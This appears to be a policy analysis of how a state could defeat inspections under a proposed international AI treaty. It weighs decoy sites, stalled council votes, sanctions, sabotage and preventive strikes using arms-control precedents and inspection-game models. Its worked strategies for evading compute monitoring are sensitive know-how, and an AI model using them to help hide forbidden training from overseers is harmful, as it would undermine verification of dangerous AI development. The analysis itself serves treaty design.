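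Purchase records take time to collect, but Estmark can usually publish them. The companies that make cooling towers and transformers keep invoices, and some of those companies are probably abroad. The invoices might show that a company with no other business bought cooling equipment for thousands of chips, and bank records might show that a government account paid for it. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new AI chips as they leave the few companies that make them. This would also help investigators check whether the factory's owner had ever ordered any. Norland could explain a lack of orders by saying that the company went bankrupt first. The records might not prove what the factory was for, but Norland would have to explain each one, and its explanations could contradict each other.

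Intercepted messages can prove purpose more directly, but only if the accuser understands them. Colin Powell played genuine intercepts to the Security Council in 2003 and still drew the wrong conclusion from them. Norland would surely cite that case.

How long the denial has to last depends on what Norland wants. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up, so eight months of undisturbed training could be very valuable, especially while the treaty was holding Norland's rivals back. If Norland only wants to finish the run, a weak cover story may be enough. But if it also wants to remain a trusted member of the treaty for the next ten years, the same 30 people have to stay silent throughout. If each has a 1 percent chance of talking in any given year, the chance that at least one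 of them talks in that time is about 95 percent.

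## Would divided accusers agree to act?

Norland's denial works if it stops the treaty's governing body from acting, by leaving enough governments unsure or giving them a welcome excuse not to act. The number needed depends on the voting rules, and under the MIRI draft it can be just one.

### The complaint procedure in the MIRI draft

Suppose Estmark's analysts now have the address of Norland's real data centre. Under the draft, Estmark notifies Norland, the director-general and the Executive Council of its concern. Norland has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Estmark is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The Council may then call for one, ask for more information, tell the technical body to gather documents and hold closed sessions, or drop the matter. Once the Council calls for an inspection, Norland has 24 hours to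 open the site. Until it does, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which should make it hard to remove several thousand chips.

These deadlines add up to six days. Scher and colleagues kept them short, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But their draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. A member that doesn't want to refuse Estmark openly can keep asking for better evidence, and by Estmark's second request Norland needed only about three more months.

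The Council's consensus rule has no exception for an accused member, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. They probably wouldn't join without that power. Norland has no seat, so it would need a Council member to veto an inspection for it, either an ally or a member tired of Estmark's complaints. If the Council later admits other powerful states, as Scher and colleagues think it may, each will also have a veto. Norland and Estmark must also both approve the inspectors, although the technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable names ready.

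### The opposite rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the default. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them support it, abstain or are absent.

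The two rules give very different results even when governments are equally doubtful. Suppose each member has a 60 percent chance of opposing Estmark's second request, independently of the others. A two-member council that requires consensus would approve the inspection 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Under the convention's rule, the inspection would go ahead more than 99 percent of the time. The second figure is too high because real governments vote in blocs, but a great power that wanted to protect Norland would still need 31 votes to block the inspection.

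The convention is also slower because the host can spend about four days bargaining over the boundary of the site after the inspectors arrive (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a concern | 5 days | 10 days |
| What stops an inspection | One Council member | Three quarters of the Council |
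| Can an accused member vote? | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the inspectors | Accuser and accused must both approve them | The director-general |
| Yearly limit | 20 in each party's territory | None |
| Penalty for an abusive request | None mentioned | Accuser may have to pay some of the cost |

The convention's rules can still hurt an accuser whose inspection finds an empty site. After every challenge inspection, the Council must consider whether the accused broke the convention, whether the request fell within the convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether the accuser should pay for the inspection. Every member state receives the inspectors' report, which must assess how well the host cooperated. Norland knows that its factory is empty, so it can cooperate fully and have that officially recorded. It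 may also take part in the review, where it could repeat the charge of harassment to the governments whose support Estmark will need next time.

Estmark would have a good defence against a charge of abuse, because a request can be mistaken without being abusive. The convention requires an accuser to supply the information behind its concern, and Estmark had satellite pictures that would have worried any competent analyst. A finding of abuse would also need 28 votes, the two-thirds majority that the Council requires for most important decisions. However, a finding that Norland had broken the treaty would need the same 28, so the accusers would find it harder to agree on what an inspection showed than to begin one.

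### Why nobody has asked for an inspection

No government has used the easier rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments had instead asked for improvised missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and other countries. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 of the 193 members had not told it where inspectors should enter the country.

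Governments do use the milder steps. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia for a clarification under Article IX, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Russia replied eight days later, within the ten-day limit. France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, the point at which a dissatisfied state may ask for a special session of all the members. An exchange of letters at that pace would use up most of the three months Norland needs.

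Greengarden, who wanted the United States to request an inspection of Syria, lists several likely reasons for not requesting one. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of having several thousand tons of chemical agents but never asked for an inspection, and one expert suspected that it was protecting its sources. The accused might demand an inspection of the accuser in return, or refuse entry and discredit the procedure. The inspectors may also find nothing, and Greengarden quotes the international lawyer Masahiko Asada's warning that an inspection "might serve as a means to declare the 'innocence'" of a state that others still suspect.

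These are informed guesses, since governments seldom explain why they did not make a request. But if Asada's worry is common, accusers fear finding nothing at a site even when nobody is trying to bait them. Greengarden replies that the convention lets an accuser make a new request whenever it has grounds. That solves the legal problem, but an accuser that has been embarrassed once may struggle to persuade its own ministers to try again.

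Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. This is plausible, but the chemical weapons record cannot confirm it, because nobody has requested such an inspection of a country without a patron either. In 2026, for example, Britain responded to reports of chemical attacks in Sudan by urging the Sudanese government to publish its own investigation (UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). A patron would also have needed 31 votes to block an inspection. If patrons matter, it is probably because they can prevent punishment afterwards, so the accuser sees little point in proving its case.

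Greengarden cites the arms control expert Jonathan Tucker's view that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more politically charged a request becomes and the more proof the accuser will need. An AI treaty could avoid this by holding regular short-notice inspections from the start, so that governments get used to seeing inspectors find nothing.

### Inspections that no government has to request

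Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation from any state. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons told the Council that the organisation's staff, by contrast, cannot start an investigation themselves and that only member states can take decisive action (OPCW 2025).

Automatic triggers would make baiting much less useful, because there would be no accuser to embarrass. If Norland's foreign minister complained of harassment, the technical body could answer that it had followed a rule Norland had signed. But decoys might work better. If Norland knew what set off an inspection, it could set one off at the factory whenever it liked, without fooling Estmark's analysts or waiting for the Council. It could also keep activity at the real site just below the trigger.

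The parties could make this harder by keeping the exact trigger secret, changing it from time to time, and not counting automatic inspections towards the yearly limit. Norland's hidden chips send no reports, so the trigger would still have to rely on indirect signs such as electricity use, which many legitimate buildings share. The parties would also have to agree on the trigger, and the MIRI draft lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions.

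The draft lets the director-general change the limits on training immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft has no similar power for inspections. Adding one could be a compromise, since inspectors could visit before the Council debated the matter.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests using agreed warning signs differently. When indicators such as an unusual rise in computing use showed danger approaching, specified kinds of AI development would slow or pause. This would avoid arguments during a crisis. But if the pause applied to every party, Norland could stage a warning sign to hold back its rivals while its own hidden run continued.

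### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, and its government later dropped chlorine on its own people. Nobody requested a challenge inspection. Instead, the OPCW created a fact-finding mission that could establish whether an attack had happened but had no authority to say who was responsible. A joint investigation with the United Nations did have that authority. When it found the Syrian government responsible, Russia disputed the findings and vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. Russia and China also vetoed UN Security Council sanctions.

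The OPCW's Executive Council did order inspections twice a year at a research centre in Barzah, near Damascus. Syria postponed the first by almost a month, citing security, and the inspectors did not see every area. Greengarden reports that the first two inspections found no sign of banned activity. The United States, Britain and France bombed the centre in April 2018, so the favourable reports had not changed the minds of Syria's main accusers.

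In April 2021, the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, so Russia could not stop it. But the suspension came seven years after the OPCW set up the fact-finding mission, and Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

Better evidence emerged only after that. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for Assad told the authorities about an undeclared site (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026, inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September, the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile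 purge* (2026).

In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). Agreement was much easier once Damascus had a new government and nobody had to decide what to do about the old one.

Syria was hiding real weapons, and its accusers had victims, samples and witnesses, whereas Estmark's staged site would be an empty factory. If governments took so long to agree about gas attacks on civilians, they would probably take no formal action over that site alone.

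### Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency has shown that a divided body can act if its rules allow it. Its board has 35 members and no vetoes, and it decides most questions by a simple majority of the votes cast. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, which requires it to declare its nuclear material. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, eleven members abstained, and two did not vote. The resolution would have failed under a consensus rule, or under the chemical weapons Council's standard, which requires the votes of two thirds of all members.

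Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared, and the agency had been asking about them since 2019. The board treated Iran's repeated failure to cooperate in explaining these traces as non-compliance, and did not have to show that Iran was building a bomb. Under an AI treaty with similar rules, members could condemn Norland for refusing to explain the factory, even if nobody had found the real site. But the board took about six years to reach its finding, and Norland would finish its training run in one year.

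The finding did not get inspectors better access either. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States joined later that month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In November the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its enriched uranium without delay. Iran responded by cancelling an inspection agreement it had made with the agency in September. The war makes it impossible to tell how Iran would have reacted to the June vote alone.

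Under the UN resolution supporting the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore veto their return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. In September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month over Russian and Chinese objections. Negotiators had agreed on this rule ten years earlier, before they knew who would want to use it. The parties to an AI treaty would probably also find it easier to agree on such a rule before anyone was accused.

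### Disagreement inside the accusing country

Estmark's politicians may disagree about what the empty factory means or how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same dispute in the nuclear test ban talks. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable, and those judgments were harder to make because inspections could also give cover to spies.

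The MIRI draft's limit of 20 is the same kind of judgment, and it affects how well decoys would work. Under Khrushchev's offer, three decoys could have used up a year's inspections. Norland would need 20 decoys to use up the quota, and the Council would probably lose patience long before then.

Daley also argues that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. In Estmark, critics of the treaty could say either that the government had sent inspectors to investigate a violation that never happened, or that Norland had fooled the inspectors and the treaty was worthless. AI companies that wanted to resume large training runs might find either argument useful. A government that valued the treaty would then have a reason to drop the matter, much as the Clinton administration had reasons to welcome the empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri.

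Domestic pressure could also hurt Norland. If the critics won and Estmark left the treaty, Norland would lose one of the main benefits of cheating, which is that its rivals still obey the limits.

### Could one determined accuser be enough?

Estmark may not need many allies. One government can start an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and three were enough to bring back UN sanctions on Iran. The MIRI draft also lets a party act alone if it has credible evidence of a dangerous violation.

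Much depends on who the accuser is. If Estmark were the United States or China, it would have a seat on the Council, its own large intelligence services and access to everything the technical body knew. It could put heavy pressure on Norland whatever the other parties thought, but it would still need the other power's consent for a challenge inspection. A smaller country would have to persuade both the United States and China.

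The rules also cannot make states willing to act. For 28 years, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have requested a challenge inspection without another member's support, but none did. Even the United States, Britain and France had never requested one before they bombed Syria's Barzah research center in 2018.

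## What could the other parties do in response?

When the inspectors leave the empty factory, Norland's hidden training run still needs about eight months. If the other parties agree to act, or Estmark loses patience and acts alone, some responses could stop the run in that time. Others would cost Norland money and make other states trust it less, but leave the hidden chips running.

### Closer inspection

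Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can respond to a violation by requiring extra monitoring or restrictions on the offender's AI activities, making the offender give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "Protective Actions", which range from computer sabotage to military strikes. The Council first has to find that a violation occurred. Proof that Norland's security service set up the factory would be enough only if every Council member agreed that staging broke the agreement.

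Extra monitoring is the remedy most likely to expose the hidden site, provided that it reaches beyond the data centres Norland has declared. Inspectors would learn little about an undeclared site from more cameras and power meters in the declared ones. Access to records could matter more than extra visits. Suppose, as an invented example, that the hidden chips could be in any of 400 other buildings, all equally likely. With the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, inspectors would have a 5 percent chance of finding the site, or 15 percent if the Council tripled the limit. If electricity and customs records ruled out 300 of the buildings, the chance would be 20 percent with 20 visits and 60 percent with 60.

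Inspectors could also track skilled researchers. A forbidden training run needs them, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the world's top AI companies employ only about 5,000. Their draft provides for the United States and China to interview people who used to work on restricted topics and to track where they work now. If several of Norland's best engineers had left their jobs for an employer nobody could identify, that would be a better lead than another building with a warm roof. But the draft also lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview, and few engineers would admit to forbidden work in front of an official from Norland.

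Giving up hardware would hurt Norland's lawful AI industry much more than its secret project, because the Council can collect only the chips it knows about. The loss might still cause the project some trouble, since Norland could no longer replace failed chips with spares from declared data centres.

To discourage withdrawal from the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could build locks into new AI chips, which would then need approval from several parties to keep working. This might affect even chips that nobody has found, because a hidden chip would stop working without approval, and requesting approval might reveal it. However, the locks would not affect chips made before the locks were required, and Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring technology.

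Sanctions are unlikely to stop the run. Norland already has its chips, and its government may think a model that the treaty forbids everyone else to build is worth a few months of lost trade. Saddam Hussein's government survived more than twelve years of sanctions.

### Two precedents from nuclear inspections

Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it, which persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare certain non-nuclear sites, such as buildings next to nuclear plants. Inspectors can now visit suspicious places with much less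 political difficulty, and they do so much more often. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system.

This supports the view that deceiving inspectors leads to harsher inspection. But six years passed between the exposure of Iraq's programme and the approval of the protocol, and Norland needs only eight months. The protocol also did little to punish Iraq, because it was meant for states in general and Iraq already faced tougher inspections ordered by the Security Council. Governments were also reacting to a real weapons programme. An empty factory would frighten them less, and some might even conclude that inspectors already had too much power.

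An AI treaty could avoid most of the delay by including the stronger powers from the beginning, even if nobody used them at first. Baker similarly recommends an early system that is incomplete but has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The MIRI draft has a little of this flexibility, because the Council can raise the limit on challenge inspections, though only by consensus.

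North Korea's reaction in 1993 shows how an accused state can resist. The IAEA, acting on intelligence from other governments, demanded a special inspection to investigate undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and in March it gave three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, the day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The IAEA had still not carried out the inspection when the two countries signed the Agreed Framework in 1994. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

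Norland could make the same threat, and the empty factory would give it a better grievance than North Korea had. Article XV of the MIRI draft is meant to make leaving unattractive. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or disable them permanently, under supervision. After it leaves, the other parties may still use force to stop it from building superintelligence.

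Leaving would therefore give a hidden project no protection, and the announcement would make other governments search harder for one. Threatening to leave might be more useful to Norland. If it gave notice the day after the inspection, it would finish its run four months before the notice expired. During those months the other parties might avoid demanding extra inspections, in the hope that Norland would change its mind. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make barriers to withdrawal effective, and cite North Korea, which carried on despite UN sanctions.

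### Force without the Council's permission

Article XII allows any party to take Protective Actions on its own if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the draft's main limits, or is about to try. The party may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, as long as the action is necessary and proportionate. Force is supposed to be a last resort, so except in an emergency the party should first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

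Staging alone would not justify force, because the article's list of relevant violations leaves out Article X, which contains the concealment clause. But Norland's factory imitates an unregistered data centre, which is on the list. The draft does not define credible evidence. Satellite pictures good enough to justify an inspection might qualify, and they would look as convincing as pictures of a real data centre until somebody went inside.

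Estmark would therefore need the whole Council's consent to visit the factory, but it could bomb the factory without asking anyone. If Norland's friends on the Council blocked the visit, the delay would help Norland only while Estmark was willing to wait, and Estmark would have lost the safest way of finding out that the building was empty.

An attack might also be hard to end. Under the draft, Protective Actions stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides the threat is over. Norland has no chips at the factory to give up, and a search thorough enough to certify the whole country might find the real site.

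### Why a government might attack without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a mathematical model of why states start preventive wars. In the model, one state decides whether to make a military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, that costs money now and makes the state more powerful later. A rival decides whether to attack before the state gains that power.

If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the two states stay at peace. If the shift in power would hurt the rival more than a war would, its threat to attack is believable, so the first state does not invest. If the shift would hurt less, the rival has no reason to attack.

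But if the first state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. The rival knows this, so a lack of proof does not reassure it, and it may attack on suspicion. War becomes more likely as the rival's information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the losses from fighting.

A simple calculation, much cruder than Debs and Monteiro's model, shows how little proof a government might need. An attack is worthwhile on average if

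p × e × S > C

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, e is the probability that an attack would remove it, S is the harm the attacker expects if the threat is real and nobody stops it, and C is what the attacker would lose by attacking. The table sets S at 100 and shows how large p has to be.

| Cost of attacking | If the attack is certain to work | If it has a 50% chance of working |
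|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 60 | 60% | Never worthwhile |

A government that thought superintelligence might kill everyone would put S very high, so even a small chance of a violation could seem to justify an attack.

Debs and Monteiro use the expected losses from war to explain why the United States invaded Iraq but not North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. The United States expected to defeat Iraq with fairly small losses, while North Korea could do severe damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. North Korea getting nuclear weapons would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options for dealing with it. They attribute the timing of the Iraq war to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made American officials treat unlikely dangers much more seriously.

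The political scientist David Lake doubts that such a calculation explains the war. In Lake's view, leaders on both sides made irrational mistakes, and Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. If Lake is right, Norland would be unwise to rely on its rivals to weigh the evidence carefully. Outsiders who rely on such calculations can also misjudge what governments will do. Debs and Monteiro judged that a preventive war against Iran would not achieve enough to justify it, but Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 anyway.

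Staging suspicious activity deliberately worsens a rival's information, which in this model makes war more likely. The danger of a strike on the factory is greatest before the inspection. Afterwards, Estmark may trust Norland less, but it no longer has a suspicious building to hit. If it still wanted to use force, it would have to attack something it could find, such as Norland's power stations or declared data centres, or try to remove the government, as the United States did in Iraq.

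### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals might threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others by building superintelligence. They might start by secretly interfering with training runs and go as far as physically attacking data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage states from making the attempt. The paper describes this situation as the likely default and also recommends that governments make it more stable.

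Staging suspicious activity would be dangerous in such a world. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that rivals would act whenever they perceived a project as an imminent threat. A fake convincing enough to attract inspectors might therefore also attract saboteurs.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on false alarms. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when China is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The mistake could set off sabotage, retaliation and escalation. But waiting for better evidence may seem even riskier, because a state that waits too long could lose permanently. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information to make their AI projects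 look less advanced than they are, whereas Norland's staging would make its projects look more advanced.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he quotes an earlier warning by RAND researchers of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His alternative includes promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects, and measures to protect those projects by hiding and dispersing them. Under an AI treaty, hiding and dispersing projects would cause trouble because it would make honest states look like Norland.

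Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence, whatever strategy governments adopt. They recommend inspections, continuing talks about which projects each side would find intolerable, and gradually escalating responses that begin with mild sabotage. Starting mildly would help in Norland's case. Hackers who tried to break into the factory's computers would soon discover that it had almost none, so the attempt would serve as a rough inspection. But a government that feared a sudden breakthrough might skip the mild steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing, and decoys make that harder.

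### Would an attack stop the hidden project?

If Norland has nuclear weapons, Estmark will probably not bomb it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that even a cyberattack could be dangerous, because the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

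In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated probabilities for a similar case. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance of Chinese sabotage that delayed the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are personal estimates about two superpowers, but Delaney's view that cyberattacks and deniable sabotage are much more likely than missiles probably applies more widely, which means nuclear weapons would protect Norland's buildings better than its computers.

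Mazarr also objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That matters less for Norland, which has a single hidden cluster of several thousand chips that Estmark would first have to find.

An attack on the factory would leave the real site untouched. If Norland said nothing about the ruins, Estmark might believe that it had destroyed the data centre and stop looking. If Norland invited journalists to see that the factory had never held any chips, it would humiliate Estmark but also show its analysts that they needed to keep searching. Either way, Norland would have learned that Estmark was willing to strike, and might move the real chips somewhere safer. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can shift training to another site even after losing a data centre, though moving several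 thousand chips would interrupt the run and might attract attention.

Norland could not count on Estmark to stop at one limited strike. If Estmark expected to find a large AI project, it might also attack the electricity grid, or hit several suspicious buildings, one of which might house the project. Norland's officials would be staking the project, and perhaps their own survival, on Estmark's restraint.

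A mistaken strike would also discredit the attacker more than a wasted inspection would. Article XII requires the attacker to publish a statement naming its target and the forbidden activity there, so Estmark would have published its mistake. If the Council found the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could impose the same remedies on Estmark, including sanctions, that it could have imposed on Norland. The United States or China could veto such a finding against itself, but a smaller attacker could not.

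It is unclear whether a sincere mistake would break the rules. Estmark could argue that the article requires only credible evidence, and that it had some. Norland could answer that bombing an empty factory is never necessary. Norland's argument would be much weaker if anyone later proved that its own security service had supplied the evidence, because the other parties could then blame Norland for the attack as well as the deception.

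## When would the tactic gain more than it costs?

Before it sets up the factory, Norland's government has to weigh lost trade, closer inspection and perhaps an air strike against one benefit, a smaller chance that the other parties find the real site before the training run ends. If it can put rough numbers on these, staging pays when

(p₀ − p₁)L > c + e × a × (S + dL)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
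|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Chance that the other parties catch the real violation if Norland only hides it | 0.30 |
| p₁ | The same chance if Norland also stages suspicious activity | 0.20 |
| L | What Norland loses if they catch it, including the model it was training | 100 |
| c | Cost of the decoy | 2 |
| e | Chance that they expose the staging and trace it to Norland | 0.5 |
| a | Chance that they then act | 0.8 or 0.2 |
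| S | Penalty for the staging | 20 |
| d | Added chance of catching the real violation under stricter inspection | 0.2 |

These numbers are illustrative, and only their size relative to L matters. The factory cuts the chance of discovery by 10 percentage points, so the gain on the left side is 10. If the parties expose the staging and act, Norland loses 20 in penalties and another 20 from the added risk to its real site. If a is 0.8, the right side is 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 18, so staging backfires. The right side falls to 6 if a is 0.2, and staging then benefits Norland. The two sides are equal when a is 0.4.

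The risk of attack needs a separate term, because a rival might bomb the factory before anyone exposes it. A 2 percent chance of an attack that costs Norland 400 adds 8 to the expected cost. The total at a = 0.2 is then 14, so staging backfires again. Even if Norland were certain the other parties would never agree on anything, the decoy and the risk of attack would together cost 10, cancelling the whole gain.

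The gain cannot exceed p₀L, so a state that hides well gains little from decoys. If Norland's chance of discovery were only 15 percent and the factory again cut it by a third, the gain would be 5, less than the cost of 6 at a = 0.2. If the odd activity made analysts look harder at the whole country, p₁ could exceed p₀, making the gain negative.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians began to study such choices seriously in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may try to break the rules without getting caught. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field, which has since spread well beyond arms control.

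*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes a simple model in which a state gets nothing for complying, gains G from an undetected violation and loses B from a detected one. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + G/B). If the gain equals the loss, inspectors have to catch more than half of violations. If the gain is four times the loss, they have to catch more than 80 percent.

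A state that fails to escape forfeits G and also suffers B, so L = G + B, and the condition for complying becomes p₀L > G. Suppose the finished model would be worth 28 to Norland. Plain hiding has an expected loss of 30, so Norland does better to keep the treaty. If it can also stage suspicious activity, and a is 0.2, the remaining risk of discovery contributes 20 to the expected loss and the staging contributes 6. The total of 26 is less than 28, so Norland now does better to cheat. The tactic could therefore lead a state to break a treaty that it would otherwise have kept.

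Other inspection games show why a state might want to use up an inspector's visits. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods while the state counts them. If a year has four quarters, the state plans one violation, and the penalty is as large as the gain, von Stengel's formula gives an inspector with two inspections a 36 percent chance of catching a violation in the first quarter, compared with 20 percent for an inspector with only one. Von Stengel also proves that if the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance, the state complies for as long as inspections remain, so exhausting them early could let the state start cheating sooner.

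But this game is about when to visit, whereas Norland's chips run all year and the inspectors don't know where to look. With 400 equally likely buildings, as in the earlier example, one wasted visit lowers their chance of finding the real site by a quarter of a percentage point. That would be worth 0.25 to Norland, far less than the decoy's cost of 2. To reach a gain of 10, the factory has to keep Estmark's best analysts busy for months or make the governing body reject the request that has the right address.

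### The covert adversary

Cryptographers have a name for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call it a covert adversary. They design procedures that let parties who distrust each other compute a joint result without revealing their private data. Most earlier work assumed either that everyone followed the procedure or that cheats would stop at nothing. A covert adversary weighs the risk of getting caught against the benefits, so the threat of detection deters it when

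chance of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating

Protecting against such a party can take fairly little work. In one design, one party sends ten copies of a scrambled program and the other opens nine at random to check them. If one copy is bad, the checker has a 90 percent chance of finding it.

Norland resembles a covert adversary, but the treaty lacks two features of these procedures. Aumann and Lindell require that an honest party is almost never blamed, because otherwise a cheat could blame a detected fault on a technical anomaly. They also require all the honest parties to identify the same cheat. These requirements in effect rule out the disagreement that *a* measures, whereas Estmark has to persuade governments that can accept Norland's denial.

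Even in cryptography, detecting a cheat does not automatically convince outsiders. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) points out that in the basic version an honest party cannot prove to a judge that anyone cheated. It proposes a certificate that anyone can check and that a malicious party cannot forge to frame an innocent one. A smaller chance of detection should then be enough to deter cheating, because cheats fear public exposure more. Treaty inspectors have nothing as conclusive, though a foreign supplier's invoice for the factory's heaters comes closer than a secret recording.

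The timing of the punishment matters too. Aumann and Lindell remark that the threat of arrest deters bank robbers less if they may keep the money. Norland likewise keeps its gains if the other parties catch it only after it has finished its model and copied it somewhere safe.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula doesn't account for timing, but stricter inspection can expose the hidden run only if it begins before the run ends. If the parties take more than eight months to respond, d is zero and only the penalty of 20 remains. The break-even value of a then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so a likely but slow response may not make staging backfire.

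*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model of AI restraint that does include time. A country that secretly breaks the agreement has a limited window in which its rival might catch it. With a 12-month window, a detection chance of about 32 percent makes cheating no better than cooperating, though a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. The chance of detection is 1 − exp(−mw), where m is the average number of findings per month and w is the window in months. At the same rate of findings, a project that needed only eight months would face a 23 percent chance of detection. Decoys that cut the rate of findings by a third over the full 12 months would also lower the chance to 23 percent. Inspections that only just deter plain hiding would therefore not deter a state that could also use decoys this good.

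Each additional decoy changes the chance of discovery, the total cost and the chance of exposure. Suppose a second decoy lowers the chance of discovery from 20 to 16 percent and a third lowers it only to 14, because analysts become harder to fool. Each decoy costs 2 and has its own 50 percent chance of exposure. With a at 0.2, Norland is 4 better off with either one or two decoys, but only 3 better off with three. This assumes a single penalty however many decoys the parties expose. In practice, a second exposure would probably make them much more willing to act.

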